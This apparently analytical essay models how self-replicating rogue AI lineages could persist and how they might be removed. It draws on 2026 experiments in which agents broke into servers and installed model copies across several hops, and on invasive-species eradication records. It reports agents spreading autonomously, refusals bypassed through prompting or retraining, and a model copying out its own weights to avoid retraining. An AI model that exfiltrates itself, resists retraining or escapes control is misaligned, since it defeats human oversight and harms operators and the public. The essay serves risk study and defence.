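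METR has since assessed the risk that agents used inside AI companies go rogue, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. Such an agent would already have its weights, fast hardware and staff to repair that hardware, all paid for by the company. The scenario in *Signals in the Noise* starts this way, with an agent that obtains extra computing inside a laboratory through requests that look legitimate before it copies itself elsewhere. The company could cut off everything such an agent needs, but only after noticing a problem.

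### The smallest group that can pay its way

Suppose each copy earns w dollars a day and costs c dollars a day to run. The copies also share a fixed setup cost, S, such as the price of a middleman who rents servers for them. The arrangement lasts T days before somebody shuts it down and the group has to pay S again. A group of n copies breaks even if its profit over that time covers the setup cost:

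n(w − c)T ≥ S

The smallest group that can cover its costs is therefore S/((w − c)T) copies, rounded up to a whole number. If w is no higher than c, no group is large enough, because each additional copy either increases the loss or leaves it unchanged.

For a 30-billion-parameter model on a rented A100, c is about $47. The other values are guesses. If the setup costs $3,000 and lasts 30 days, the threshold depends on earnings as follows.

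| Earnings per copy per day | Profit per copy per day | Smallest group that breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| $47 or less | None | No group does |
| $50 | $3 | 34 |
| $60 | $13 | 8 |
| $75 | $28 | 4 |
| $100 | $53 | 2 |
| $150 | $103 | 1 |

This is the AI counterpart of a strong Allee effect. If each copy earns $60 a day, eight copies make a small profit, while a lone copy makes $390 in a month and can't pay the $3,000. Giving it $3,000 at release would only postpone the problem until the second month. But the threshold depends heavily on earnings and disappears at about $147 a day, which is modest for a competent programmer and may be for a competent agent.

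Large groups may have the opposite problem. If all the copies sell the same service or run the same fraud, each new one lowers what the others can earn, so w falls as n rises. This limits the population's size, much as food supply limits animal populations.

Breaking even is also not enough for growth. Leave the shared cost aside and suppose that a new copy costs k dollars to start, and that a copy lasts L days on average. If it spends all its profit on new copies, its reproduction number is:

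R = (w − c)L/k

A copy that earns $60 a day and lasts 30 days makes $390 in profit. If starting a new copy takes a week's rent of $329 in advance, R is about 1.2. A lone founder with that R has roughly a one-in-six chance of establishing a lasting lineage in the birth-death model. If providers find and close the accounts after 15 days instead of 30, R falls to 0.6 and the lineage is certain to die out. Halving the time to detection could therefore prevent a copy with small profits from establishing a lasting lineage, even if defenders never find every copy.

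On stolen machines, c and S can both be close to zero, so the smallest viable group is a single copy, even if it earns nothing. Its R depends on how many suitable machines it can find before someone removes it. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before companies detect an intrusion, which would allow many rounds of copying at an hour each. A copy that keeps an expensive GPU busy might not last that long, since the owner presumably wants to use it.

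### What can starve each kind of lineage

A lineage that runs on stolen weights needs the most resources. If the model is large, each copy needs a cluster that costs thousands of dollars a day, and taking away a few servers can stop it. The weights may also exist in only a few places outside the developer's network. If defenders delete all of those copies, the lineage can't restart without a new theft. Both weaknesses would shrink if the model passed its abilities on to a smaller one, which Air and colleagues mention as a possibility.

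An open-weight lineage can always replace lost weights, because anyone can download them again. But it can run out of machines, especially if it relies on break-ins and owners secure their GPU servers. If it rents machines, it can also run out of money. Among the kinds of lineage that don't depend on an AI provider, it is the cheapest to run, and a model that fits on a gaming card can run on far more machines than one that needs two H100s.

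A rented-intelligence lineage needs very little hardware. The files that distinguish one such agent from another take up about 50 kilobytes, less than a millionth of the size of a 30-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, and the software that runs them is free. Some hosting companies offer adequate servers for free. But the agent stops running when the provider closes its account, unless it has another account ready.

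Copies that share an account all stop running if that account is cut off, so ten of them are no safer than one against that risk. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists other ways to stop such agents, including closing their servers and blocking their payments, but an agent can get around each of them, for example by changing providers or moving to another host. As of March 2026, according to the essay, only the most sophisticated models could work as long-running agents, so a small number of companies would be able to cut them off. As open-weight models improve, an agent could escape that control by switching to one of them. It would then need its own GPU and, like any other open-weight copy, would have to find machines or money.

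## How reliably AI systems have produced working copies in tests

An escaped copy that can keep running founds a population only if it also makes new copies faster than people remove them. In 2026, three research groups measured how often AI agents successfully copied a model to another machine. Air and colleagues used weakly protected servers with data-centre GPUs. Guan and colleagues, led from the University of Toronto, released their AI-driven worm in a simulated company network. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, used cheap household devices. The best agents succeeded more often than not, but nobody removed copies in these tests, so none measured R directly.

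### Making one working copy

Air and colleagues told each agent in a single prompt to break into a named server, find the login details stored there and install a working model with its harness. The server ran a web application that the researchers had built with one easily exploited flaw. Some models refused the task in many runs, and the published success rates exclude those runs. The last column of the table counts them as failures.

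| Model | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate | Rate with refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
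| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* highlights the rise from 6 to 81 per cent in a year. The two Claude models behind those figures came out only nine months apart, in May 2025 and February 2026. Model size doesn't explain all of the progress, since only the newer of the two 35-billion-parameter Qwen models ever succeeded. Developers have since released more capable models than any in the table, and these would probably succeed more often on the same task.

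The main obstacles came after the break-in. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the server in 30 of its 47 runs, but it found the model's files in only 12 and finished transferring them in nine. All nine copies worked. Claude Opus 4.5 took over the server every time but produced only six working copies, mostly because the model it had installed didn't respond. Air and colleagues attribute most of the late failures to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of context, the amount of text a model can consider at once. Opus 4.6 had largely overcome these engineering problems.

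They also cite an earlier experiment in which a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts. The researchers had given it direct access to the target, so it did not have to break in. Long tasks are hard partly because the chances of completing each step multiply. An agent that completes each of eight steps 90 per cent of the time completes all eight only 43 per cent of the time. For this reason, UK AISI cautioned that a model could pass every component test in *RepliBench* and still be unable to replicate from start to finish.

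Zhou and Freeman found the same gap in small models on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of the nine types of device tested. But models with up to 30 billion parameters made mistakes when they had to combine the steps into a full replication cycle.

### Copies that make further copies

A population needs copies that can make further copies, so Air and colleagues tested whether a successful copy could attack another server and install a copy there. They called each such step a hop. They usually saved the state of a machine on which a copy had succeeded and started many new attempts from it. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19 per cent of runs at the first hop, 9 per cent at the second (10 of 114) and 6 per cent at the third (6 of 94).

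These results probably don't show a lineage weakening with each generation. The copies gained control of the target more often at the later hops, in 94 and 96 per cent of runs compared with 64 per cent at the first. They failed afterwards, while moving and installing the model. Each hop also had a different target, and chance could easily produce the difference between 9 and 6 per cent. The weights are identical at every hop, so there is no obvious reason for the model itself to get worse, although leftover files and settings on the copied machine could interfere with it.

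Replication can also fail because the model refuses the task. This happened in 327 of 421 runs at the third hop, where only 1 per cent of all runs produced a working copy. Air and colleagues point out that somebody who releases an agent on purpose can avoid most refusals by choosing the prompt carefully or retraining the model. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, likewise notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards.

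In most runs the researchers' own software started the agent on the new machine. Air and colleagues also tried a version in which the agent that had installed the copy launched it against the next target itself, which is closer to what a rogue lineage would have to do. This worked in 2 of 32 runs for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and 1 of 16 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, about 6 per cent each. The researchers describe these rates as close to those for the first hop. With so few successes, the true rate for the larger model could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 per cent.

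The researchers' most striking result is a chain of copies across three continents. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland, and from Finland to India, exploiting a different flaw each time with no human help after the first prompt. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the test. A single success doesn't establish a success rate. If each hop had the one-in-three chance that this model achieved on the first target, a chain of three would succeed about once in 27 tries.

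Guan and colleagues ran their worm longer and gave it more freedom to choose its targets. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that included servers, workstations and small connected devices. Every machine had at least one planted weakness. On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest line of descent reached seven generations, and runs reached about five on average.

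The individual agents in that experiment were unreliable, and Guan and colleagues attribute the worm's success to persistence, as many copies kept returning to difficult targets until an attack worked. The copies also shared what they found, so a password discovered by one could give another access to a machine. A lone founder has no other copies to learn from, and this disadvantage is a weak Allee effect.

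In Zhou and Freeman's version, the targets were eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete the full cycle, and it reached all eight devices in four of five trials. With so few trials, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 38 to 96 per cent.

Copies may also get better at replicating from one generation to the next. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that Zhou and Freeman let small models leave notes for later copies. Success at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. If setup is the step that limits replication, such an improvement could raise R from 0.6 to 1.1, giving a lineage that would certainly have died out a chance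 of survival. The notes would not help the founder, though, because it has no predecessors.

### Whose weights the agents copied

In several tests, the agent installed a different model from the one it was running on, though news reports tend to describe all of these results as AI systems copying themselves.

| Test | Model that did the work | Model installed on the new machine |
|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues, open-weight models | Qwen | The same Qwen model |
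| Air and colleagues, closed models | Claude or GPT, on its developer's servers | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |
| Guan and colleagues | An open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one A100 | The same model, but only on machines with a suitable GPU |
| Zhou and Freeman, eight emulated devices | GLM-5.2, on a separate server | A model small enough for the device |

Claude Opus 4.6 successfully installed Qwen in 81 per cent of attempts. Claude's own weights stayed with Anthropic, so the test is no evidence that a frontier model can exfiltrate itself.

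The choice of model to install also affects the lineage, because descendants inherit that model's abilities. Suppose every agent gets five attempts before somebody removes it. Opus 4.6 would leave about four copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. At a success rate of 19 per cent, each of those would leave 0.96 copies on average, so the lineage would eventually die out. If Opus installed Qwen3.6-27B equally well, each descendant would leave about 1.7 copies, so the smaller, cheaper model would be the better choice.

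In the Toronto experiment, most kinds of target could not run a language model. Copies on those machines consisted only of the harness and sent their requests to infected machines with GPUs. They resemble the rented-intelligence lineages described earlier, except that the model runs on another victim's machine. The figure of 20.4 copies therefore overstates how many could have continued alone. If one GPU machine fails, the others take over its work, but removing all of them would stop every copy in the network.

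GLM-5.2 was too large for the emulated devices, so it ran elsewhere. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists this among the limits that Zhou and Freeman acknowledge. The small models on the devices could answer requests, but GLM-5.2 still directed the spread. A biologist would hesitate to call this reproduction, because the small models could not have made copies of their own without outside help.

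To test whether cheap devices could also run the model itself, Zhou and Freeman split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory and costing about $55. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. No single box could hold the model, so an escaped copy relying on such boxes would have to control 15 of them before it could run. If each box were online 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be online together less than half the time.

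A smaller model can run on one machine but is less capable. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) describes running a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters on a single small computer, also with 4 gigabytes of memory. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, more than 30 times as fast as the 15 boxes. It followed simple rules, but when Saxton asked it to switch on a light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it tried to. The version with 4 billion parameters would not fit alongside the computer's normal work. One home test with six prompts proves little, but it illustrates a trade-off, since a model small enough to fit on such a device may not be competent enough to copy itself to another.

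### How fast the copies multiplied

Each hop in the chain across continents took 54 minutes on average, near the top of the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues give for each replication. If every copy made one attempt an hour and a third of those attempts worked, the population would double about every two and a half hours.

The Toronto worm spread far more slowly. It grew from one copy to about 21 in a week, which is 4.4 doublings, or one every 38 hours. That average includes the later days, when few uninfected machines were left, so the worm must have spread faster at first. Even so, the comparison suggests that when an agent has to find its own way into a variety of machines, moving the files takes up little of the total time.

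Doubling times can be converted into R. In the birth-death model, if a population would double every T days without removals, and a copy lasts L days on average, then:

R = 0.69 × L/T

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Zhou and Freeman estimated that the doubling time on household devices was a matter of days. If it is three days, R is above 1 only if copies last longer than 4.3 days on average. If they last ten days, the median time companies take just to detect an intrusion, R is 2.3. A lineage that copies itself slowly can therefore persist where nobody looks for it, and the owner of a television box is less likely to look than the operator of a GPU server.

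### From success rates to R

Success rates can be converted as well. If a copy makes m attempts before somebody removes it, and each attempt produces a working copy with probability s, then:

R = m × s

| Success per attempt | Where it comes from | Attempts needed for R above 1 | R with 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | Claude Opus 4.6 installing Qwen | 2 | 8.1 |
| 33% | Qwen3.6-27B | 4 | 3.3 |
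| 19% | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first hop | 6 | 1.9 |
| 9% | The same model, second hop | 12 | 0.9 |
| 6% | Third hop, or the agent launches the next step itself | 17 | 0.6 |

A copy could make seventeen attempts in less than a day if each took an hour. Success rates that look low therefore don't prevent a population from growing, as long as the copy can find enough targets and nobody interrupts it.

A single escaped copy can also easily fail to establish a lasting lineage when R is above 1. Suppose s is one third and copies get four attempts on average, so that R is 1.33. If every copy gets exactly four attempts, the first copy has a 57 per cent chance of establishing a lasting lineage. If copies can be removed at any moment, the chance is 25 per cent, because many are removed before they make an attempt.

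The formula treats attempts and removal as separate matters, but a failed attack can itself alert a defender. Let q be the chance that a failed attempt leads to the copy's removal, and assume that nothing else does. The average number of successes before removal is then:

R = s/((1 − s) × q)

An agent that succeeds 81 per cent of the time has an R of about 4 even if its first failure always ends its run. At a success rate of one third, R is above 1 only if fewer than half of failures lead to removal, and at 6 per cent, only if fewer than about one in 16 do. An unreliable agent therefore can't simply make up for its failures by trying more often when defenders are alert. This is probably the main reason the rise from 6 to 81 per cent matters, although it would matter much more if Opus 4.6 had been installing copies of itself.

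### What the tests can't supply

Palisade Research, the group behind the experiments by Air and colleagues, has also published a simulator of a worst-case outbreak, according to The Decoder. Any such forecast needs two numbers that the experiments did not measure, and repeating the experiments in the same laboratories would not provide them.

Air and colleagues did not measure the share of real machines that are both vulnerable to the agent and able to host a copy. They told each agent which server to attack, and the server always had enough GPU memory. Most machines that an agent examines on the internet will not meet both conditions. If f is the share that does, a copy has to examine at least 1/(f × s) machines before it is removed for R to reach 1.

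| Share of machines that are suitable | s = 81% | s = 33% | s = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 120 | 300 | 1,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 | 170,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1.2 million | 3 million | 17 million |

The success rate, s, changes these numbers by a factor of about 14, but plausible values of f could change them by a factor of thousands. So even a perfect measurement of s would leave R almost unknown.

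The share also depends on the model, since a smaller model fits on more machines and a more skilful one can get into more of them. In the Toronto tests, the worm read published security notices and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training ended. An ordinary worm carries a fixed list of flaws, so patching those flaws can stop it. Because an AI-driven worm can learn to exploit new flaws, f would recover somewhat after each round of patching, whenever new flaws appeared before owners had updated their machines.

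The removal rate is also missing. Guan and colleagues left out defenders, which made their network easier to infect than a real one. They had good reason to do so, because they wanted to know whether the agent could reason its way through a varied network. They also left out features that would hide the worm or make it harder to remove. Their worm was therefore weaker than one that a criminal might build to last, and a poor guide to how that version would behave under attack.

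### Were the tests too easy?

Critics of the experiments mostly accept the results but dispute what they imply. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Air and colleagues largely concede the point. Their targets had no firewall for web traffic, no intrusion detection and no limits on repeated requests, and they note that real applications rarely leave login details where these did.

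They reply that AI hacking skills are improving anyway, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't make 81 or 33 per cent a good estimate of s on the internet, because a lineage also has to break in. However, they used general-purpose harnesses and did not train any model for the task, so somebody who put more work into the agent could probably raise the rates.

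The objection about heavy traffic is weaker for smaller models. The file on Saxton's small computer was 768 megabytes, less than a hundredth of the 119 gigabytes the largest Qwen model needed. Transferring it would hardly stand out on a home connection, though a model of that size is nowhere near able to replicate.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, criticized the Anthropic study more broadly. Nolan quotes him as calling the experiment "engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the agents, the instructions told them to spread, and anyone could connect to the devices without a password. In his view, this was neither hacking nor self-replication. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, instead saw the study as a reminder to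 watch for capability thresholds.

Kurtzer's factual points are right, and Zhou and Freeman had disclosed the most important ones. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also mentions that they had removed some security steps. They call their replication results an upper bound on success in the real world, and Saxton quotes them as admitting, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". It is still disputed whether their tests justify a warning that small models may be months away from replicating on such devices. The tests show that several steps work separately, but they are much weaker evidence about how often the steps would work together.

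Several critics also stress that the models only did what researchers told them to. The experts quoted by Live Science worry more about criminals using AI agents than about AI acting on its own. One of them described the Palisade agent as "a worm with a planner attached". Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, likewise considers the threat less novel than it seems.

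This objection is relevant to how often rogue lineages will start. Air and colleagues distinguish a model's ability to replicate from its tendency to try, and they measured only the ability. They cite mixed evidence on the tendency. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus took steps to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after researchers had trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

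Once a lineage exists, its founder's motive makes little difference to R, because an agent that a criminal told to spread and one that decided to spread on its own face the same shortage of suitable machines. R does depend on whether each later copy keeps trying to spread, and the third-hop refusals show that a prompt that works on the founder may not work on its descendants.

### The forecast for small models

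Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 at replication by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They call this a rough estimate. As of early December, that deadline is still a few weeks away, but no model with 30 billion parameters or fewer has completed the Anthropic test in their results or those of the other two groups.

A small model had already completed the full cycle on easier hardware five months before the forecast. Qwen3.6-27B, which has fewer than 30 billion parameters, broke into servers, installed itself and launched its successors in a chain across three continents. Every server in the chain had a data-centre GPU for it to run on, and a separate agent handled the copying, which left each agent with a shorter task. The forecast therefore concerns whether small models can do without such help on devices they have not seen before.

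Matching GLM-5.2's test result would not be enough for a small model to sustain a lineage without a data centre, because the model would also have to do the same work on the captured devices. GLM-5.2 passed the test while running on its own server, at a server's speed. The only speed Zhou and Freeman have demonstrated for a 26-billion-parameter model on television boxes is 0.39 tokens a second.

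## How invaders are detected and eradicated

Nobody tried to remove the copies in the tests of AI self-copying. Conservationists and agricultural agencies have recorded more than 2,000 attempts to remove introduced species since the nineteenth century. They often succeed when a population is small or lives on an island. A population becomes easier to find but harder to wipe out as it ages.

### Success rates for weeds, insects and island mammals

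The most widely cited figures on how size affects eradication come from Californian weeds. *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand* reports that Rejmánek and Pitcairn (2002) examined attempts to eradicate 53 infestations of 18 species over 28 years. According to EPPO, the plant health organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, eradication was almost always possible at about one hectare. It succeeded in about 30 per cent of infestations between 1 and 100 hectares and about 25 per cent of those between 100 and 1,000. Most of the decline in success is therefore between the one-hectare infestations and those of up to 100 hectares. With only 53 infestations, the difference between 30 and 25 per cent could easily be chance. Costs rose so steeply with area that Rejmánek and Pitcairn thought success unlikely above 1,000 hectares.

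Tobin, Kean and colleagues (2014), in *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs*, compiled data on 672 programmes to eradicate insects and their relatives in 91 countries. Of the 505 with a known outcome, 395 (78 per cent) succeeded. A larger infested area lowered the odds of success here too, but only by a factor of about 1.3 for each tenfold increase. If a programme covering one square kilometre had an 85 per cent chance of success, one covering 1,000 square kilometres would still have a 72 per cent chance. According to the line Tobin and colleagues fitted to their data, the cost would rise from about $560,000 to about $10 million in 2005 dollars.

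Whether people could detect the pest mattered much more. The odds of success were about eight times as high for species that were easy to detect, for example with traps that release the insect's own scent. Programmes succeeded against about 86 per cent of moths and 87 per cent of flies, but only 59 per cent of beetles. Insects that feed inside wood or under bark were the hardest to eradicate.

These rates are probably too high. Tobin and colleagues think their data almost certainly favour successes, because agencies are reluctant to publicise failures. Agencies also tend not to attempt eradication when a pest is already widespread, so many of the most hopeless cases never enter the data. This may be one reason area seems to matter so little for insects.

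The evidence that speed itself matters is mixed. EPPO's *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (2012) describes an analysis of 136 campaigns against 75 species of invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. Local campaigns succeeded more often than regional or national ones, but the time managers took to react made no significant difference. However, a second analysis by the same researchers, of 173 campaigns, found that reaction time was important. A fast response probably helps mainly by keeping the infested area small, and some species spread slowly enough that a late response can still work.

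The highest success rates come from islands. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,550 attempts to clear introduced vertebrates, almost all of them mammals, from 998 islands. Its success rates are based on completed attempts and exclude islands that the animals later reinvaded. The last column of the table counts those islands as failures.

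| Target | Succeeded | Failed | Reinvaded | Success rate | With reinvasions as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 545 | 74 | 135 | 88% | 72% |
| Mice | 51 | 19 | 7 | 73% | 66% |
| Cats | 80 | 12 | 5 | 87% | 82% |
| Pigs | 24 | 2 | 1 | 92% | 89% |
| All vertebrates | 1,081 | 146 | 167 | 88% | 78% |

Half of the successful rat eradications took place on islands of about 10 hectares or less. The success rate was 82 per cent on islands where people live, though Spatz and colleagues note that failures are underreported.

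Eradication has a far worse record on continents than on islands. In the 1990s, Bomford and O'Brien wrote in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* that nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced pest animal from any continent, despite numerous attempts. An island limits how far the animals can spread before anyone acts, and the sea slows their return.

### Late detection and the last survivor

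Suppose a population starts with one founder and doubles every T days, and nobody notices it for D days. The number of individuals at detection is then about:

N = 2^(D/T)

The Toronto worm doubled about every 38 hours. If defenders took ten days to notice it, which is the median for company intrusions, they would face about 80 copies, compared with nine if they took five days. Halving the delay reduces the number of copies to its square root, so faster detection helps most when growth is fast. This calculation stops working once the population runs out of room. It also describes average growth, and lineages that survive long enough to be detected are usually larger than average.

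Now suppose that defenders search once, and that the search finds each individual independently with probability q. The chance that it finds all N is:

chance of complete removal = q^N

If a search has a 99 per cent chance of removing each individual (q), it has a 90 per cent chance of removing all of a population of 10 and a 37 per cent chance for a population of 100. For 1,000, the chance is about one in 23,000, although the search still removes about 990 of them. In the worm example, a single search would have a 45 per cent chance of removing every copy if the worm were detected after ten days, and a 91 per cent chance if it were detected after five.

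If defenders repeat the search k times, each individual escapes every time with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of complete removal becomes:

(1 − (1 − q)^k)^N

The table combines the two calculations for a search that finds 99 per cent of individuals.

| Doublings before detection | Individuals | One search | Two searches | Three searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 92% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
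| 5 | 32 | 72% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 128 | 28% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.003% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 20 | About 1 million | 0% | 0% | 35% |

Each search leaves only a hundredth of the individuals present, so a population 100 times larger needs just one more search. If real populations behaved like this, starting late would cost money but seldom prevent eradication.

Survivors breed between rounds of killing. If each round kills 90 per cent of the rats and they don't breed, four rounds reduce 1,000 rats to an average of 0.1 survivors, which means about a 90 per cent chance that none is left. If their numbers triple between rounds, it takes seven rounds to get the average that low. If their numbers grow tenfold, the killing only keeps pace with the births, and the campaign can go on forever.

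Survivors may also differ from the animals that died. Suppose a search finds 99 per cent of rats because, on average, one rat in 100 never enters a trap. A population of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such rat, and repeating the search with the same traps does not raise the chance of eradication above that. Managers have to use a different method to kill the rats that avoid traps.

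A weakness that every individual shares has the opposite effect. If a treatment works on all of them or none, and it works 99 per cent of the time, the chance of complete removal is 99 per cent regardless of population size. Managers come closest to this when they treat a whole area instead of looking for individuals. In 1999, Australian authorities discovered the black-striped mussel, a Caribbean species, in a 12.5-hectare bay in Darwin Harbour, probably within six months of its arrival. They closed the bay and killed all the mussels with bleach and copper sulphate. Managers use poison in a similar way on islands, and it was used in 95 per cent of the successful rat eradications that Spatz and colleagues recorded.

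However, a shared weakness can disappear. *Review of rat invasion biology* (Russell, Towns and Clout, 2008) mentions mice on Lord Howe Island that became resistant to poison after its long use there.

### One rat on an island

The calculations treat q as fixed, but animals can become harder to catch when there are few of them. *Intercepting the first rat ashore* (Russell et al., 2005) describes the best-known demonstration, an experiment with one rat in New Zealand.

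Researchers fitted an adult male Norway rat with a radio collar and released it on Motuhoropapa, a rat-free island of 9.5 hectares. According to the paper's *Supplementary Methods*, they followed the rat for 26 days while it settled, then set up 15 stations around its home range. Each station had a baited trap, a piece of wax to record tooth marks and an inked tunnel to record footprints. Radio tracking showed that the rat stayed nearby at night and was probably coming across the stations. After several nights, the team added five traps baited with salmon and salami around its den. Later they brought in trained dogs.

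The rat evaded all of this and swam more than 400 metres to a neighbouring island, where the team put out more traps. One caught it 18 weeks after its release, as Scoop's *Rodent Gives Conservationists Slip for Four Months* reported. The team had hunted it for about 12 of those weeks. They knew that the rat existed, which island it had started on and, for much of the time, where it slept, whereas managers looking for a real invader usually know none of this.

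This rat was an extreme case. Russell, Beaven and colleagues (2008), in *Testing island biosecurity systems for invasive rats*, released more male rats one at a time on three islands. About half of the 13 rats successfully released, including the first, were dead or trapped within 14 days. The times for the other rats were consistent with a constant daily chance of capture. If the number of rats still free halves every 14 days, a rat has about a one-in-70 chance of lasting as long under pursuit as the first one did. But that chance isn't negligible if rats keep arriving. Another rat moved into a building and was still free when its collar failed after two months.

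A lone rat on a rat-free island is hard to catch partly because it has plenty to eat. One rat was a third heavier by the time the team recovered its body, 49 days after release. The rats ate peanut butter smeared on tree trunks but avoided traps and other unfamiliar devices, so the devices probably deterred them, not the bait. Russell, Clout and Towns (2007), in *Early Detection and Eradication of Invading Rats*, warn that methods that work on a dense, hungry population may fail against the first few arrivals. Even a dense grid of bait stations can deter a newcomer. Traps already in place when the rat arrived worked better than traps set in response, perhaps because everything on the island was equally unfamiliar to a new arrival.

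New Zealand nevertheless has a good record against real arrivals. In the review by Russell and colleagues, 85 per cent of responses with traps or poison prevented rats from reinvading. Some lone rats also die before anyone notices them, so a single undetected rat is less dangerous than the experiment might suggest. The experiment measured how long a rat could evade capture, and the team deliberately chose a male, which could not found a population alone.

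### Populations that stay small for years

Some introduced species remain scarce for years or decades before spreading quickly. Ecologists call this delay a lag phase. The spongy moth, for example, had its first major outbreak in Massachusetts about 20 years after it escaped there.

Some lags are only apparent. A population that doubles every year takes ten years to grow from one individual to about 1,000. If people first notice it at that size, they may think it lay dormant for a decade and then suddenly began growing rapidly, although it grew at the same rate throughout. Better monitoring would make many lags look shorter.

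In a true lag, the population produces fewer surviving offspring per individual at first than it does later. An Allee effect can cause this. So can a poor match between the species and its new environment, until the species evolves or the environment changes. Some species can't spread until another species they depend on arrives. Ornamental fig trees grew in Florida for decades without producing fertile seed, and they began to spread only after their pollinating wasps arrived. People can also prolong a lag without realising it. Russell and colleagues describe cases in which routine trapping on an island may have kept a breeding population of rats small without eliminating it.

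A long lag before an invasive species spreads gives managers more time to act, but only if they know the species is there. It can also mislead them into leaving a harmless-looking species alone until it is too widespread to remove. A rogue AI population could also go through a lag, for example if its copies barely replaced themselves until somebody published a new flaw in common software. Its small size in the first months would then be poor evidence that it would stay small.

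### Three conditions for eradication

To eradicate an invader, managers must remove individuals faster than the population replaces them, reach every individual, and keep others from entering. Failing at any of these can undo years of work.

The first condition for eradication, as Panetta and Timmins state it in *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions*, is that removal must be faster than increase at all population densities. This is hard to meet because a campaign usually gets less efficient as the population shrinks. Suppose trappers catch 100 rats a month from a population of 250 that adds 50 a month. The population shrinks quickly at first. Once only ten rats are left, they may add two a month while the trappers, who now rarely come across a rat, catch one. The population then recovers to the size at which catches match births, and stays there as long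 as trapping continues. An Allee effect can eliminate the last few individuals, but managers can't count on one in animals that reproduce without a mate.

Reaching every individual can also be a legal problem, since managers may need permission to work on private land. *A little goes a long way when controlling invasive plants for biodiversity* considers plants inherently harder to eradicate than animals because their seeds can survive in the ground for a long time. Even after removing every visible plant, managers have to return until the last seed has sprouted or died. The American weed *Helenium amarum* took 39 years to eradicate in Queensland, although it grew mainly at one site of just over 50 hectares.

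*Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand* treats the third condition, preventing re-entry, as the most important. This follows from the definition of eradication the paper uses, which requires that recolonisation be unlikely. The 135 rat reinvasions that Spatz and colleagues left out of their success rate show how often this condition fails. On islands within a few hundred metres of the New Zealand coast, rats may swim ashore every year. Permanent trapping can keep these islands almost free of rats, but Russell and colleagues think that calling the rats eradicated then means little. Open-weight AI models create a similar problem because anyone can download them again.

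Bomford and O'Brien compare the costs of eradication and control over time. Eradication requires intense effort for a limited period, after which the damage and expense end. Control is cheaper in any one year, but its costs and the damage continue indefinitely. If one of the three conditions can't be met, an attempt at eradication may cost as much as a successful one and still leave managers paying for control.

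### Declaring a population gone

Managers can prove that a species is present by catching one individual, but to declare it absent they have to decide how much unsuccessful searching is enough. For most pests, international practice allows them to declare eradication after suitable monitoring has found nothing for at least two to three generations. Tobin and colleagues used the same rule to decide whether a pest that reappeared had survived or had arrived again.

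An empty search is stronger evidence of eradication if it was more likely to find survivors. Suppose managers initially give a population a 50 per cent chance of having survived. Three empty surveys in a row reduce that chance to 0.8 per cent if each survey had an 80 per cent chance of detecting survivors, but only to 42 per cent if each had a 10 per cent chance. Managers can measure the detection rate by releasing a known number of marked animals, as Russell's team did with its rats.

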